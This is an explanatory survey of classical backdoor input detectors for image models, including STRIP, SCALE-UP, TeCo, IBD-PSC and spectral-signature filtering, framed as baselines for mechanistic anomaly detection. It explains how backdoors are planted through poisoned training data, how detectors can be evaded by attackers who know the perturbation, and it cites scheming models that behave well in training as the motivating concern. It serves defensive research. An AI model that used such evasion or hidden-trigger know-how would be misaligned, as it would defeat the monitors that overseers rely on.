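# Classical backdoor input detectors as baselines for mechanistic anomaly detection

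## Backdoored models and the task of spotting a triggered input

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a pattern, a phrase or some other property the attacker chose. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built an early example in a network that finds American traffic signs in photographs from a car-mounted camera and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. Their trigger was a yellow square, roughly the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign. When it was present, the network misclassified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The backdoor also worked on a real sign. The researchers stuck a Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit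 sign with 95% confidence.

Gu and colleagues did this without changing the network's design. They pasted the square onto copies of training images, gave those copies the wrong label, and trained the network on these poisoned examples together with the original images. The square perfectly predicts the label of the poisoned examples, so learning to detect it lowers the training loss. In the traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present.

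A backdoor can use a tiny trigger and few poisoned examples. For handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the corner was enough of a trigger. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, altered 600 of 50,000 training digits, and the resulting model classified any digit carrying a small square as a 7. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, needed 250 poisoned examples in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten classes.

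People usually check a new model by measuring its accuracy on images held back from training. Those images are clean, so they never trigger the backdoor. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) therefore describes an attack by both the model's accuracy on clean inputs, which should stay unchanged, and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label.

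| Model and trigger | Clean accuracy, backdoored model | Clean accuracy, ordinary model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, yellow square (Gu and colleagues) | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| Traffic signs, flower (Gu and colleagues) | 90.2% | 90.0% | 93.7% |
| Digits, small square (Gao and colleagues) | 98.86% | 98.62% | 99.86% |
| CIFAR-10, one pixel (Tran and colleagues) | 92–93% | 92–93% | close to 90% |

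In two of the four rows, the backdoored model is slightly more accurate on clean images than the ordinary one. A buyer who compared accuracies would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

The square in Gao and colleagues' digit model is an input-agnostic trigger because it forces the same output whatever input it is added to. A source-specific trigger works only on inputs from certain classes, such as the digits 1 and 2, and has little or no effect on the rest.

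### Three tasks that share the name "detection"

Papers on backdoors use "detection" for three tasks, which Guo and colleagues distinguish by whether the defender inspects the training set, the finished model, or the input. A good score on one task is weak evidence about performance on the others.

Someone who trains a model on data from outside sources may want to find the poisoned examples, delete them and retrain. Two methods for finding them are spectral signatures, from Tran and colleagues, and activation clustering, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. Both need the training set, which a company that downloads a finished model does not have.

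That company might instead ask whether the model contains a backdoor at all. The company has the weights and perhaps some clean data, but no example of the trigger. Gao and colleagues explain that this is hard because a visual trigger can have any shape, colour, size or position in the image, and the attacker has no reason to provide a sample.

The remaining task is to decide whether an input to a model already in use triggers a backdoor. Gao and colleagues built STRIP to do this at inference time, so it has to classify the input before anyone acts on the model's output. Spectral signatures and activation clustering were built for a different purpose, so when either appears in the same table as STRIP, at least one of the three methods is probably being used for something its designers did not intend.

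In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano expected recognising an attack to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor in a model "at rest", which he thought was likely to be very difficult. He reasoned that someone judging an input already has the trigger somewhere in that input and only has to recognise it, while someone examining a model at rest has to search for it among all possible inputs. He also described a harder version of the recognition task, in which the defender commits to a detection algorithm before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor. He thought a defender who reliably won that game would have shown something about our ability to tell mechanisms apart inside a model.

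Detecting triggered inputs is the easier problem, but a detector that works on inputs gives no warning before the first attack, and it has to catch that attack immediately.

### From triggers to unusual reasons

Christiano's interest in backdoors came from a more general problem. Suppose a model predicts what the cameras in a vault will show over the next hour. Normally it predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will be there. If a robber is about to swap in a good fake, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is the attempt to flag inputs on which a model produces its output through a different internal mechanism than on trusted inputs, without requiring anyone to understand either mechanism.

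Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, divides a MAD task into three parts: a model, a set of trusted inputs on which the model's behaviour is assumed to be normal, and a set of untrusted inputs that the detector must sort into normal and anomalous. The defender may see untrusted inputs while building the detector, but without labels, because labels would make this ordinary supervised learning. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, set up the task in much the same way, but also assume that the defender knows nothing about how the model was trained or on what data.

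In this definition, "normal" means only "as on the trusted set", so if a few triggered inputs get into that set, the backdoor counts as normal. If the set lacks some legitimate kind of input that the model handles differently from the rest, a detector working as intended will flag those inputs too.

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that are unlike the rest, while MAD looks for inputs that the model processes in an unusual way. An input can be anomalous in one sense and not the other. A stop sign half covered in snow is a statistical outlier as an image, perhaps unlike anything in the trusted set, but the network may still recognise it by its outline and lettering, as it does any stop sign. When a handwritten digit has one bright pixel added in the corner, only one of its 784 pixels has changed, so it is an ordinary digit by most measures of similarity, yet a different part of the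 network determines the output. The output can also be the same whether the processing is normal or anomalous. In an example from Keenan and colleagues, a classifier can output "airplane" because it found the features of an airplane or because it found a checkerboard trigger.

There is no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, and Jenner calls finding a definition arguably the biggest part of the problem. This is the main reason MAD researchers work with backdoors. An experimenter who backdoors a model adds a second mechanism and knows which inputs trigger it, so it is easy to tell whether a detector works. The experiment can also be run on very small models. Researchers don't have this advantage with the failures that motivate the field. As Keenan and colleagues note, they cannot reliably obtain models that came to reason deceptively on their own, so they use planted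 backdoors as a stand-in.

It is unclear how well backdoored models stand in for scheming ones. A backdoored model is trained on examples of its bad behaviour, whereas the worry is that a scheming model would misbehave without such training. Jenner points out that this difference can change which methods make sense. Further training on trusted data is a decent defence against backdoors, because the model may forget the trigger. It would be pointless against a model that behaved well throughout training and is waiting for a chance to misbehave, since the trusted data is just more of what it was trained on. He also concedes that benchmarks with a known right answer might all be bad proxies for realistic cases, and that it might be hard to tell whether they are.

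Backdoor detection and anomaly detection also differ in what they assume. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests detectors on models that answer by a faulty rule when certain names appear in the prompt. It notes that work on backdoors typically assumes a rare codeword or pattern in the input, while anomaly detection tries to assume nothing about where the odd behaviour comes from. A classical detector that relies on some property of triggers can therefore do very well on backdoors and be useless for anything else.

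### What a baseline is for

Security researchers had been building detectors for years before MAD was named, and Jenner expected their methods to serve as strong baselines, the simple methods that a new one has to beat. The detector of Keenan and colleagues, for instance, compares the model's errors on a new input with its errors on trusted inputs across many slightly altered versions of the weights. This complexity is justified only if a much simpler method does worse when given the same model and the same trusted inputs. If the new method also had a batch of unlabelled attacks, a higher score might come from the extra data alone.

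The plainest baseline for MAD starts from a representation, the vector of a model's internal activations on one input, usually from one layer. The digit network in *BadNets* has a layer of 512 units just before its output, so at that layer every image becomes a list of 512 numbers. The detector's builder runs the trusted set through the model, collects the representations, and computes their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much they vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. A new input with representation $h$ then gets as its score the Mahalanobis distance

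$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)},$$

which is the distance from the trusted mean, scaled by how much trusted data varies in each direction.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect of the scaling. The trusted representations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along the other, with no correlation between them. A point 10 units from the mean along the first axis has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, which is ordinary for a trusted input, while a point only 5 units away along the second has a distance of 5, which almost no trusted input would reach. With 512 trusted images or fewer, the covariance matrix estimated from our 512-number representations has no inverse, so the builder has to drop some directions or smooth the estimate.

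Chen and colleagues argued in 2018 that a poisoned network assigns the same label to a clean input and a triggered one for different reasons. In the clean input it detects features of the target class, while in the triggered input it detects features of the original class together with the trigger. They expected this difference in mechanism to show in the activations, which is why the distance between activations might help reveal it. The argument is plausible, but an outlier in activation space does not necessarily indicate a different mechanism. A snow-covered stop sign may well produce unusual activations even when the network classifies it normally. An attacker who knows that the activations are monitored can also sometimes keep them looking normal.

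### What the detector sees, and how to score it

Johnston and colleagues distinguish two settings. In online detection, the detector judges each input as it arrives, using only the model and the trusted set. In offline detection, it judges a whole batch of unlabelled inputs together. The batch helps because triggered inputs tend to resemble one another inside the model. One triggered input might pass as a slightly odd clean input, but fifty that deviate in the same direction produce more variance in that direction than the trusted data has. Johnston and colleagues suggest offline detection for situations where some bad outputs are tolerable and the aim is to reduce them over time, and online detection for situations where even one failure is unacceptable.

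In either setting, the detector usually scores each input and flags it as suspicious if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of clean inputs that are flagged, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of triggered inputs that are not. Some papers instead report the true negative rate, which is one minus the FRR, and the true positive rate, which is one minus the FAR.

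Suppose five clean inputs score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and four triggered inputs score 5, 6, 8 and 9. With the threshold at 4.5, the detector flags one of the five clean inputs and all four triggered ones, so the FRR is 20% and the FAR is 0%. Raising the threshold to 7.5 reduces the FRR to 0%, but the triggered inputs at 5 and 6 now pass, so the FAR rises to 50%. Lowering one rate generally raises the other. When Gao and colleagues lowered the FRR of STRIP from 3% to 2% to 1% on digits with the square trigger, the FAR rose from 0.75% to 1.1% to 1.85%.

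AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random anomalous input above a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one triggered and one clean input. The triggered input scores higher in all but two pairs (5 against 7 and 6 against 7), so the AUROC is 18/20, or 0.9.

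The detector with an AUROC of 0.9 still misses half of the attacks if its owner tolerates no false alarms. The problem is worse when attacks are rare. If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, an FRR of 1% produces about a hundred false alarms for every real attack. AUROC does not reflect this because it does not depend on how common attacks are.

A defender also knows less than a researcher testing a detector. Setting a threshold for a chosen FRR requires only clean inputs, and Gao and colleagues set theirs from the spread of scores on held-out clean images. Measuring the FAR requires triggered inputs, which they had because they planted the backdoor themselves. A defender facing an unknown trigger can choose how many false alarms to tolerate, but cannot measure how many triggered inputs the detector misses.

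## Perturbation tests on a single input

A defender who has clean images but no example of the trigger can still test a suspicious input by changing it, running the model again, and checking whether the output changes as much as it would for a clean image. STRIP (strong intentional perturbation) is the best-known test of this kind. Gao and colleagues started from the idea that a normal prediction depends on the whole image. If the image contains a trigger that works on any image, the prediction depends almost entirely on the trigger, so ruining the rest of the image should barely affect the prediction.

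STRIP needs the model's output probabilities and a small set of clean images, which can be unlabeled. It does not use the model's weights or activations.

### Blending and entropy in STRIP

When an input $x$ arrives, STRIP makes $N$ copies of it and blends each copy with a different clean image, drawn at random from the held-out collection. Blending here means adding the pixel values of the two images with fixed weights, so the result looks like a double exposure. The model then classifies all $N$ blends. If it gives class $i$ the probability $y_{n,i}$ on the $n$-th blend, and there are $M$ classes, the entropy of that prediction and the score of the input are

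$$H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\,\log_2 y_{n,i}, \qquad H(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n .$$

The entropy is 0 bits when the model puts all its probability on one class and about 3.3 bits when it spreads probability evenly over ten classes. STRIP flags $x$ if $H(x)$ is at or below a threshold.

In an example with made-up numbers, a CIFAR-10 classifier receives only three blends of a clean dog photograph with other images. On the blend with a ship, the model gives dog and ship 50% each, which is an entropy of 1 bit. On the blend with a frog, it gives frog 50% and dog and cat 25% each, or 1.5 bits. On the blend with a truck, it gives truck 90% and dog 10%, or 0.47 bits. The average entropy is 0.99 bits. Suppose the same photograph now carries a trigger whose target class is "horse", and the model gives horse 99% and one other class 1% on every blend. The average entropy is then 0.08 bits,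 so a threshold of 0.28 bits flags the triggered photograph but not the clean one.

STRIP's score measures how unsure the model is on each blend, which isn't quite the randomness of the predicted classes that Gao and colleagues describe. If the model labelled the three clean blends ship, frog and truck with complete confidence, each prediction would have zero entropy, and STRIP would flag the clean dog even though all three labels differ. The test works because networks tend to be unsure about blended images. This uncertainty varies by model. The average entropy for clean images was 0.97 bits in one of the CIFAR-10 models but only 0.196 in a model of handwritten digits, which leaves much less room for a threshold below it.

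To set the threshold, the defender computes $H$ for a set of clean images, fits a normal distribution to the scores, and picks the point below which the desired share of clean images would fall. For an FRR of 1%, that point is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. The CIFAR-10 model's scores had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so the threshold should be about 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27. The reported value is 0.28, and the difference is probably rounding. The same calculation for the digit model gives 0.024, compared with a reported 0.026. For an FRR of 0.05%, the digit model's threshold is negative, and STRIP would never flag anything because entropy can't be negative.

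### The original trials

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). For each dataset and trigger, they scored 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, using 100 blends per image.

| Dataset and trigger | Clean entropy, mean (standard deviation) | Threshold at 1% FRR | FAR at 1% FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 0.196 (0.074) | 0.026 | 1.85% |
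| MNIST, heart | 0.189 (0.071) | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 (0.30) | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 (0.31) | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB, small trigger | 0.53 (0.19) | 0.081 | 0% |

Entropy clearly separated clean colour images from triggered ones. With the small CIFAR-10 trigger, the lowest entropy of any clean image was 0.029, and the highest of any triggered image was below 0.00000001. The detector missed none of 2,000 triggered images. The true FAR could still be as high as roughly 0.15%, but that would also be a good result.

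The abstract gives an overall FAR of less than 1% at an FRR of 1%. This is true of the average, which the paper puts at 0.46% when comparing STRIP with other defences. But almost 2% of triggered images passed with the square trigger on digits, which contradicts the statement in the body of the paper that an FRR of 1% always brings the FAR below 1%.

STRIP also worked against several harder triggers on CIFAR-10. With a 90% transparent trigger that a person could barely see, the FAR was 0.10% at an FRR of 0.5%. A *Hello Kitty* picture laid over the entire image at 70% transparency gave no errors, but the margin was narrow, with the lowest clean entropy at 0.0035 and the highest triggered entropy at 0.0024. When one model contained ten backdoors, each with its own trigger and target class, the highest FAR for any of them was 0.1%. Gao and colleagues also examined triggered images that STRIP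 had missed and found that most were harmless, because the trigger had failed and the model had not given the attacker's label.

A hundred extra classifications per input would be too slow for many uses. On the traffic signs, with a 20-layer network, about ten blends were enough to separate the two groups completely. Making ten blends took 0.1 ms and classifying them took 6.025 ms, while an ordinary prediction took 4.63 ms, so running the prediction and the check one after the other takes more than twice as long as the prediction alone. A defender cannot measure the FAR while choosing $N$, so Gao and colleagues suggest raising $N$ until the standard deviation of the clean entropies levels off.

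### Triggers that blending can disable

All of these trials used input-agnostic triggers, which work on blended images just as they do on any others. A source-specific trigger works only on images from certain classes. If a trigger affects only aeroplanes, blending a triggered aeroplane with a truck weakens the aeroplane features that the backdoor depends on, and the model's prediction may become as uncertain as it would be for a blend without the trigger.

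Gao and colleagues tested this, although they had excluded such triggers from the attacks STRIP was meant to stop. They planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model that was supposed to make it classify images from seven classes, from aeroplanes to frogs, as horses. The trigger succeeded on 98.2% of images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Clean and triggered images still had visibly different entropy distributions, and a defender who had some triggered examples could probably have used this difference. The researchers conceded that STRIP appears to be ineffective without such examples, and they left the problem to future work. They expected two other defences from the period to be ineffective too. According to both *NTD* (2021) and *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), most countermeasures were ineffective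 against source-specific triggers.

Blending can also damage the trigger. The attacks WaNet, which warps the whole image very slightly, and ISSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image, appear in nearly every later comparison. Both work on images from any class, but neither uses a fixed patch that stays recognisable when a second photograph is blended in. STRIP does little better than guessing on them in later tests. Later methods mostly run the same experiment with a different perturbation.

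### Amplified pixels: SCALE-UP

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, multiply the image instead of blending it. With pixel values between 0 and 1, they multiply every value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in turn, cut off anything above 1, and have the model label each version. The score, which they call scaled prediction consistency, is the share of versions that keep the original label:

$$\mathrm{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}\mathbf{1}\{C(n\cdot x)=C(x)\}, \qquad S=\{3,5,7,9,11\},$$

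where $C(x)$ is the label the model gives to $x$, and the term in the sum is 1 if the labels agree and 0 if they do not. A high score counts as suspicious. At a factor of 11, every value above about 0.09 becomes 1, so most of a photograph turns white. A clean dog might keep its label at a factor of 3 and lose it from 5 upwards, for a score of 0.2, while a triggered dog that stays a horse throughout scores 1. With five factors there are only six possible scores, so the defender has few thresholds to choose from.

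SCALE-UP assumes that a trigger survives amplification, and perhaps even becomes stronger, while ordinary features lose their effect. Guo, Li and colleagues prove a version of this for kernel regression, a simplified model, as the number of poisoned training examples approaches the number of clean ones. Attackers normally poison far fewer, just over 1% in the case of STRIP's digit model. The theorem may help explain models that have heavily overfitted the trigger, but the case for SCALE-UP has to rest on its measured results.

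The test needs only the predicted label, so it can be used on a commercial service that returns nothing else. The basic version needs no clean images. A second version uses about 100 per class to correct for a difference between classes, since clean images keep their labels under amplification much more often in some classes than in others.

On CIFAR-10, the basic version had an average AUROC of 0.928 over six attacks and the corrected version 0.933. On Tiny ImageNet the averages were 0.905 and 0.909. The gain over STRIP came from the attacks that blending disables. On CIFAR-10, the basic version scored 0.918 on WaNet and 0.945 on ISSBA, while STRIP scored 0.475 and 0.498. On the patch from *BadNets*, STRIP was slightly better (0.989 against 0.971). The check slowed prediction by only about 5% when all versions of the image went through the model in one batch.

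One experiment shows how much SCALE-UP's AUROC depends on which images count as triggered. With only 0.4% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor worked on fewer than 70% of the images with the trigger. SCALE-UP's AUROC was above 0.95 for the images on which the backdoor worked, but only above 0.8 for all images with the trigger. The first number is arguably the relevant one for someone who wants to block attacks.

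Unlike blending, multiplication is limited by the maximum pixel value. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, point out that a white square trigger disappears once everything around it has turned white, and the backdoor stops working. A clean image with only pure black and pure white pixels does not change, so it keeps its label and looks suspicious. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) also describes vanishing triggers and tries to prevent them by learning a mask that keeps the effective part of the trigger while the image is scaled.

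Hou and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.672 for SCALE-UP against WaNet on CIFAR-10, far below the 0.918 in the original paper. The dataset and attack are nominally the same, but the backdoored models are different, and the test images may also differ because the original trials added slightly noisy copies. A gap this large is a reason to treat any single AUROC for these methods with caution.

### Uneven robustness: TeCo

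STRIP and SCALE-UP both rely on triggered images being unusually stable. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that a trigger's stability depends on how the image is corrupted. The paper tested 15 standard types of corruption, such as Gaussian noise, at five levels of severity. The model's accuracy on clean images fell at a similar rate under most types, while triggers survived some types easily and failed almost at once under others.

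The method, TeCo, turns this into a test for one image. For each of 15 types of corruption, it raises the severity and records the first level at which the label changes, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of the 15 levels, and a high score counts as suspicious. With only four types, for example, a clean image whose label changes at levels 3, 3, 4 and 2 gets a score of 0.71. A triggered image whose label changes at level 1 under two types and never under the other two has levels 1, 1, 6 and 6, and gets a score of 2.5.

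So TeCo needs the trigger to be robust in a different pattern from ordinary image features, but the trigger does not have to dominate. Liu and colleagues suspect that this difference comes from training a model on two objectives at once, correct labels for clean images and the attacker's label for triggered ones. The model learns the trigger as a shortcut, and nothing in the training makes this shortcut robust to every kind of damage. For three quite different attacks, they found that the difference in robustness between clean images and their triggered versions grew during training as the model learned the backdoor. This supports their explanation, which they present as a hypothesis.

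Like SCALE-UP, TeCo needs only the final label and no clean images. Its average AUROC was 0.943 (with a standard deviation of 0.036 between attacks) over seven attacks, five datasets and both convolutional networks and vision transformers. STRIP's averages on the same models ranged from 0.55 to 0.89.

TeCo can require 75 extra classifications per image, for fifteen corruption types at five severity levels. Liu and colleagues name this as the main limitation, although fewer severity levels usually gave similar results. The claim that TeCo needs no clean data is true of its score, but a defender also has to choose a threshold, and has nothing to base it on without clean images. When the researchers fixed the threshold at 1 for every model, TeCo classified about 79% of images correctly, well below what a user might expect from an AUROC of 0.943. The version of SCALE-UP that uses no clean images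 has the same problem.

### Amplified parameters: IBD-PSC

Hou and colleagues kept the idea of amplification but applied it to the model, whose parameters have no upper limit. They use the batch normalisation layers, which many image classifiers contain. Such a layer first standardises a feature $a$ with its mean $\mu_a$ and variance $\sigma_a^2$, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and a learned shift $\beta$:

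$$b = \gamma\,\frac{a-\mu_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\epsilon}} + \beta ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 1.5 makes the layer's output 1.5 times as large. Do this in several layers in a row and the features at the end of the network become very large.

The method, IBD-PSC, starts from the last layer and amplifies one more layer at a time until the model gets more than 60% of a small set of clean images wrong. Call the number of amplified layers at that point $k$. The defender keeps five altered models, with the last $k$, $k+1$, and so on up to $k+4$ layers amplified. Each new input goes through the original model, which gives it a label $y'$, and then through the altered ones. The score is the average probability that the altered models give to that same label:

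$$\mathrm{PSC}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=k}^{k+n-1}\hat F_i(x)_{y'}, \qquad n=5,$$

where $\hat F_i$ is the model with its last $i$ layers amplified. A score above 0.9 counts as triggered. If the five models give a clean cat's label 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 0.4 and the cat passes.

Hou and colleagues offer a proof that a large enough amplification always produces this effect, assuming that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud. In a backdoored model, the target class includes triggered images from every other class, so its cloud must be the widest, and a point very far from the centre most probably belongs to the widest cloud. Amplification moves the features of every image far from the centre and therefore into the target class. A clean image of a cat loses the label "cat", while a triggered one already has the target label and keeps it. The claim that the target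 class has the widest cloud assumes that the trigger works on all or nearly all inputs, so the proof does not cover source-specific triggers.

The same reasoning suggests a problem with clean images that belong to the target class, because they also have the target label already. Hou and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10. In the model with the *BadNets* patch, SCALE-UP wrongly flagged 73% of clean images from the target class and 29% of the others. IBD-PSC flagged only 0.2% and 1.9%, apparently because the altered models become less confident about clean target images even where they keep the label. But in the WaNet model, IBD-PSC flagged 69% of clean target images and 8% of the rest. If the ten classes are equally common, its overall FRR there is about 14%, even though its AUROC on the same attack is 0.984.

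IBD-PSC's average AUROC was 0.992 on CIFAR-10, 0.969 on the traffic signs and 0.990 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Every older method failed on some attacks in these trials. IBD-PSC beat SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10, but the size of the margin is unclear. Hou and colleagues report an average of 0.731 for SCALE-UP, while the seven individual scores printed next to that figure average 0.874. The reported average may include further attacks.

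IBD-PSC needs much more than the other tests. The defender must have the weights, a network with batch normalisation, and some labelled clean images (100 in these trials) to choose how many layers to amplify. Amplifying every layer reduced the AUROC to 0.664 on a trigger blended into the whole image, and to 0.224 on an attack that leaves the labels of its poisoned examples correct. Amplifying a single layer was also unreliable. With one attack, even amplifying the first layer by a factor of 100,000 moved fewer than 1% of clean images into the target class.

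*PSBD* (2024) perturbs the model more simply, using dropout, which switches off units at random. Its score is the model's confidence in the predicted class without dropout minus its average confidence in that class over several runs with dropout. Dropout tends to change the predicted class of clean images but often leaves that of triggered images unchanged. The dropout rate is hard to choose because the best value depends on the backdoor, which the defender knows nothing about.

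An attacker who knows which perturbation a defender uses can weaken any of these tests. In one published trial, such an attack lowered SCALE-UP's AUROC below 0.5.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use perturbation tests as baselines and have adapted them to other kinds of model. *TED++* (2025), which builds on TED, ranks TED and IBD-PSC among the most effective defences of their type. TED++ screens a model's activations layer by layer instead of using perturbation. For text, Gao and colleagues had already suggested replacing random words instead of blending images.

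Object detectors return a set of boxes and labels for each image rather than a single label, so they need a different statistic. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) introduces TRACE, which measures how much the detections vary under background changes and under what the paper calls focal changes. TRACE needs only the model's outputs.

*STEP* (2026) provides the most informative recent results for judging the older methods. It compares detectors on a backdoored speaker-recognition model, with seven attacks. STRIP had an average AUROC of 0.904. It was almost perfect where the trigger was a tone or natural sound added to any recording, as its premise would predict, but fell to about 0.76 on the attacks it detected least well. SCALE-UP scored between 0.499 and 0.501 on every attack. *STEP* attributes this to a difference between audio and images, since amplifying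 a trigger works in image models that normalise all inputs by the same constants. If an audio model adjusts the volume of each recording separately, making a recording louder has no effect. A perturbation that hardly ever changes a prediction would be expected to give an AUROC this close to 0.5.

TeCo did worse than chance, with an average of 0.228. Triggered recordings were generally more even in their robustness than clean ones, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found in images. Reversing the score would raise the average to 0.772, but a defender without triggered recordings could not know to reverse it. Reversal would also lower TeCo's score on one of the seven attacks from 0.854 to 0.146. The new method in *STEP*, which also measures how stable predictions are, averaged 0.979.

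*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) introduces TRIM, a method for images. Like STRIP, TRIM perturbs the input, but it tries to remove the trigger and checks whether the label changes, whereas STRIP relies on the trigger surviving the perturbation. TRIM divides the image into regions with a general-purpose segmentation model, then paints over one region at a time with plausible content and reclassifies the image. If the label changes, TRIM treats that region as suspicious. Finally, it repaints all the suspicious regions together and returns the label of the repaired image. It needs no clean images and no access to the model beyond its predictions.

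Removing the main object from an image can also change the label, so Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy exclude large regions from the test, since these probably contain the main object or the background. They set the size limit by experiment. The method therefore depends on the trigger being smaller than the main object. They also report success against triggers blended across the whole image, though it is hard to see how the method could detect these under a size limit. Two triggers in one image can also hide each other's effect, because repainting the weaker one does not change the label while the stronger one remains. The lowest attack success rate with TRIM was 1.16%, and the highest clean accuracy was 87.87%.

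*DetectViT* (2026) does not perturb the input, but it also depends on the type of trigger. It is designed for vision transformers, in which several attention heads each select which parts of the image to use. A patch trigger draws all the heads to the same spot, and a measure of their agreement detected three patch attacks almost perfectly. On a fourth attack, with a trigger blended into the image, the heads did not converge and the measure failed completely. *DetectViT* needs a second signal for that case, based on how much the entropy of the attention varies.

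## Filters that look for poisoned training examples

Perturbation tests can catch an attack only when a triggered input arrives, but a trainer who has the training set can look for poisoned examples beforehand. Poisoned examples carry the target label, so the images with that label are a mix of many clean examples and a few that the attacker added. The filters in this section run the training data through the trained model, compare the representations of examples that share a label, and try to pick out the poisoned ones.

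The filters get less reliable as the share of poisoned examples shrinks, and papers measure that share in different ways. Guo and colleagues distinguish the poisoned share of the whole training set from the poisoned share of one class. If an attacker adds 250 images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, the added images make up 4.8% of that class but 0.5% of the training set. Studies of image filters usually report this as ε = 5%, where ε is the number of poisoned images divided by the 5,000 clean ones.

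### A direction with too much variance

The method of Tran and colleagues, spectral signatures, starts by training a network on the whole suspect dataset. For each label, it takes the representation $R(x_i)$ of every example from a late layer and subtracts the class mean $\hat R$. It then finds the top singular vector $v$ of these centred representations, which is the direction in which they vary most. The score of an example is its squared projection on that direction:

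$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

The trainer removes the highest-scoring examples from every class, since the target class is unknown, and trains a new network from scratch. The number removed from each class is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the trainer expects in the target class. If the trainer expects at most 250 in a dataset with ten classes, the filter removes 375 images per class, and at least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed images are clean.

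A small group far from the class mean stretches the cloud of representations in its own direction. Write $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ for the covariances of the clean and poisoned populations, and $\Delta=\mu_D-\mu_W$ for the gap between their means. With ε now the poisoned share of the class, the covariance of the mixture is

$$\Sigma_F=(1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D+\varepsilon\Sigma_W+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

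The last term adds variance along the gap and none at right angles to it. If this term is large enough, $v$ points roughly along the gap, and the poisoned examples get high scores.

Tran and colleagues prove a lemma about how large the gap has to be. Suppose neither population has a variance above σ² in any direction. If

$$\lVert\mu_D-\mu_W\rVert^2\;\ge\;\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

then some threshold exists such that fewer than a share ε of the clean examples score above it and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned examples score below it. At ε = 5%, the squared gap must be at least 120σ², so the gap must be about 11σ. At ε = 1%, it must be about 24σ. Fewer poisoned examples add less variance, so they have to lie further away to be noticed.

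The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution but gives a very loose bound for most, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constants. Their measurements suggest how far the condition could be relaxed. When they added planes with a trigger to the class "bird", the largest singular value of the centred representations rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. With cars labelled as cats, the largest rose from 1,017 to 1,884.

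The mean representation of the bird class, which has a length of about 79, moved by only 6.2. If 500 of the 5,500 images were poisoned, as in the paper's plots, this shift implies a gap of about 68 between planes and birds. The clean birds have a standard deviation (σ) of about 17 in their most variable direction (1,194 divided by the square root of 5,000). The gap is then about 4σ, half of what the lemma requires at that share of poisoned images. Yet the filter missed at most 7 poisoned images in every trial that had 500 of them and birds as the target.

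The main experiments used a standard residual network and eight pairs of source and target classes, four chosen by hand and four at random. The trigger was either a single pixel, an X shape or an L shape, with a random position and colour. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives the share of triggered images that a network trained only on clean data misclassifies as the target class.

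| Target class | Poisoned images added | Attack success before filtering | Poisoned images missed | Attack success after retraining | Network trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
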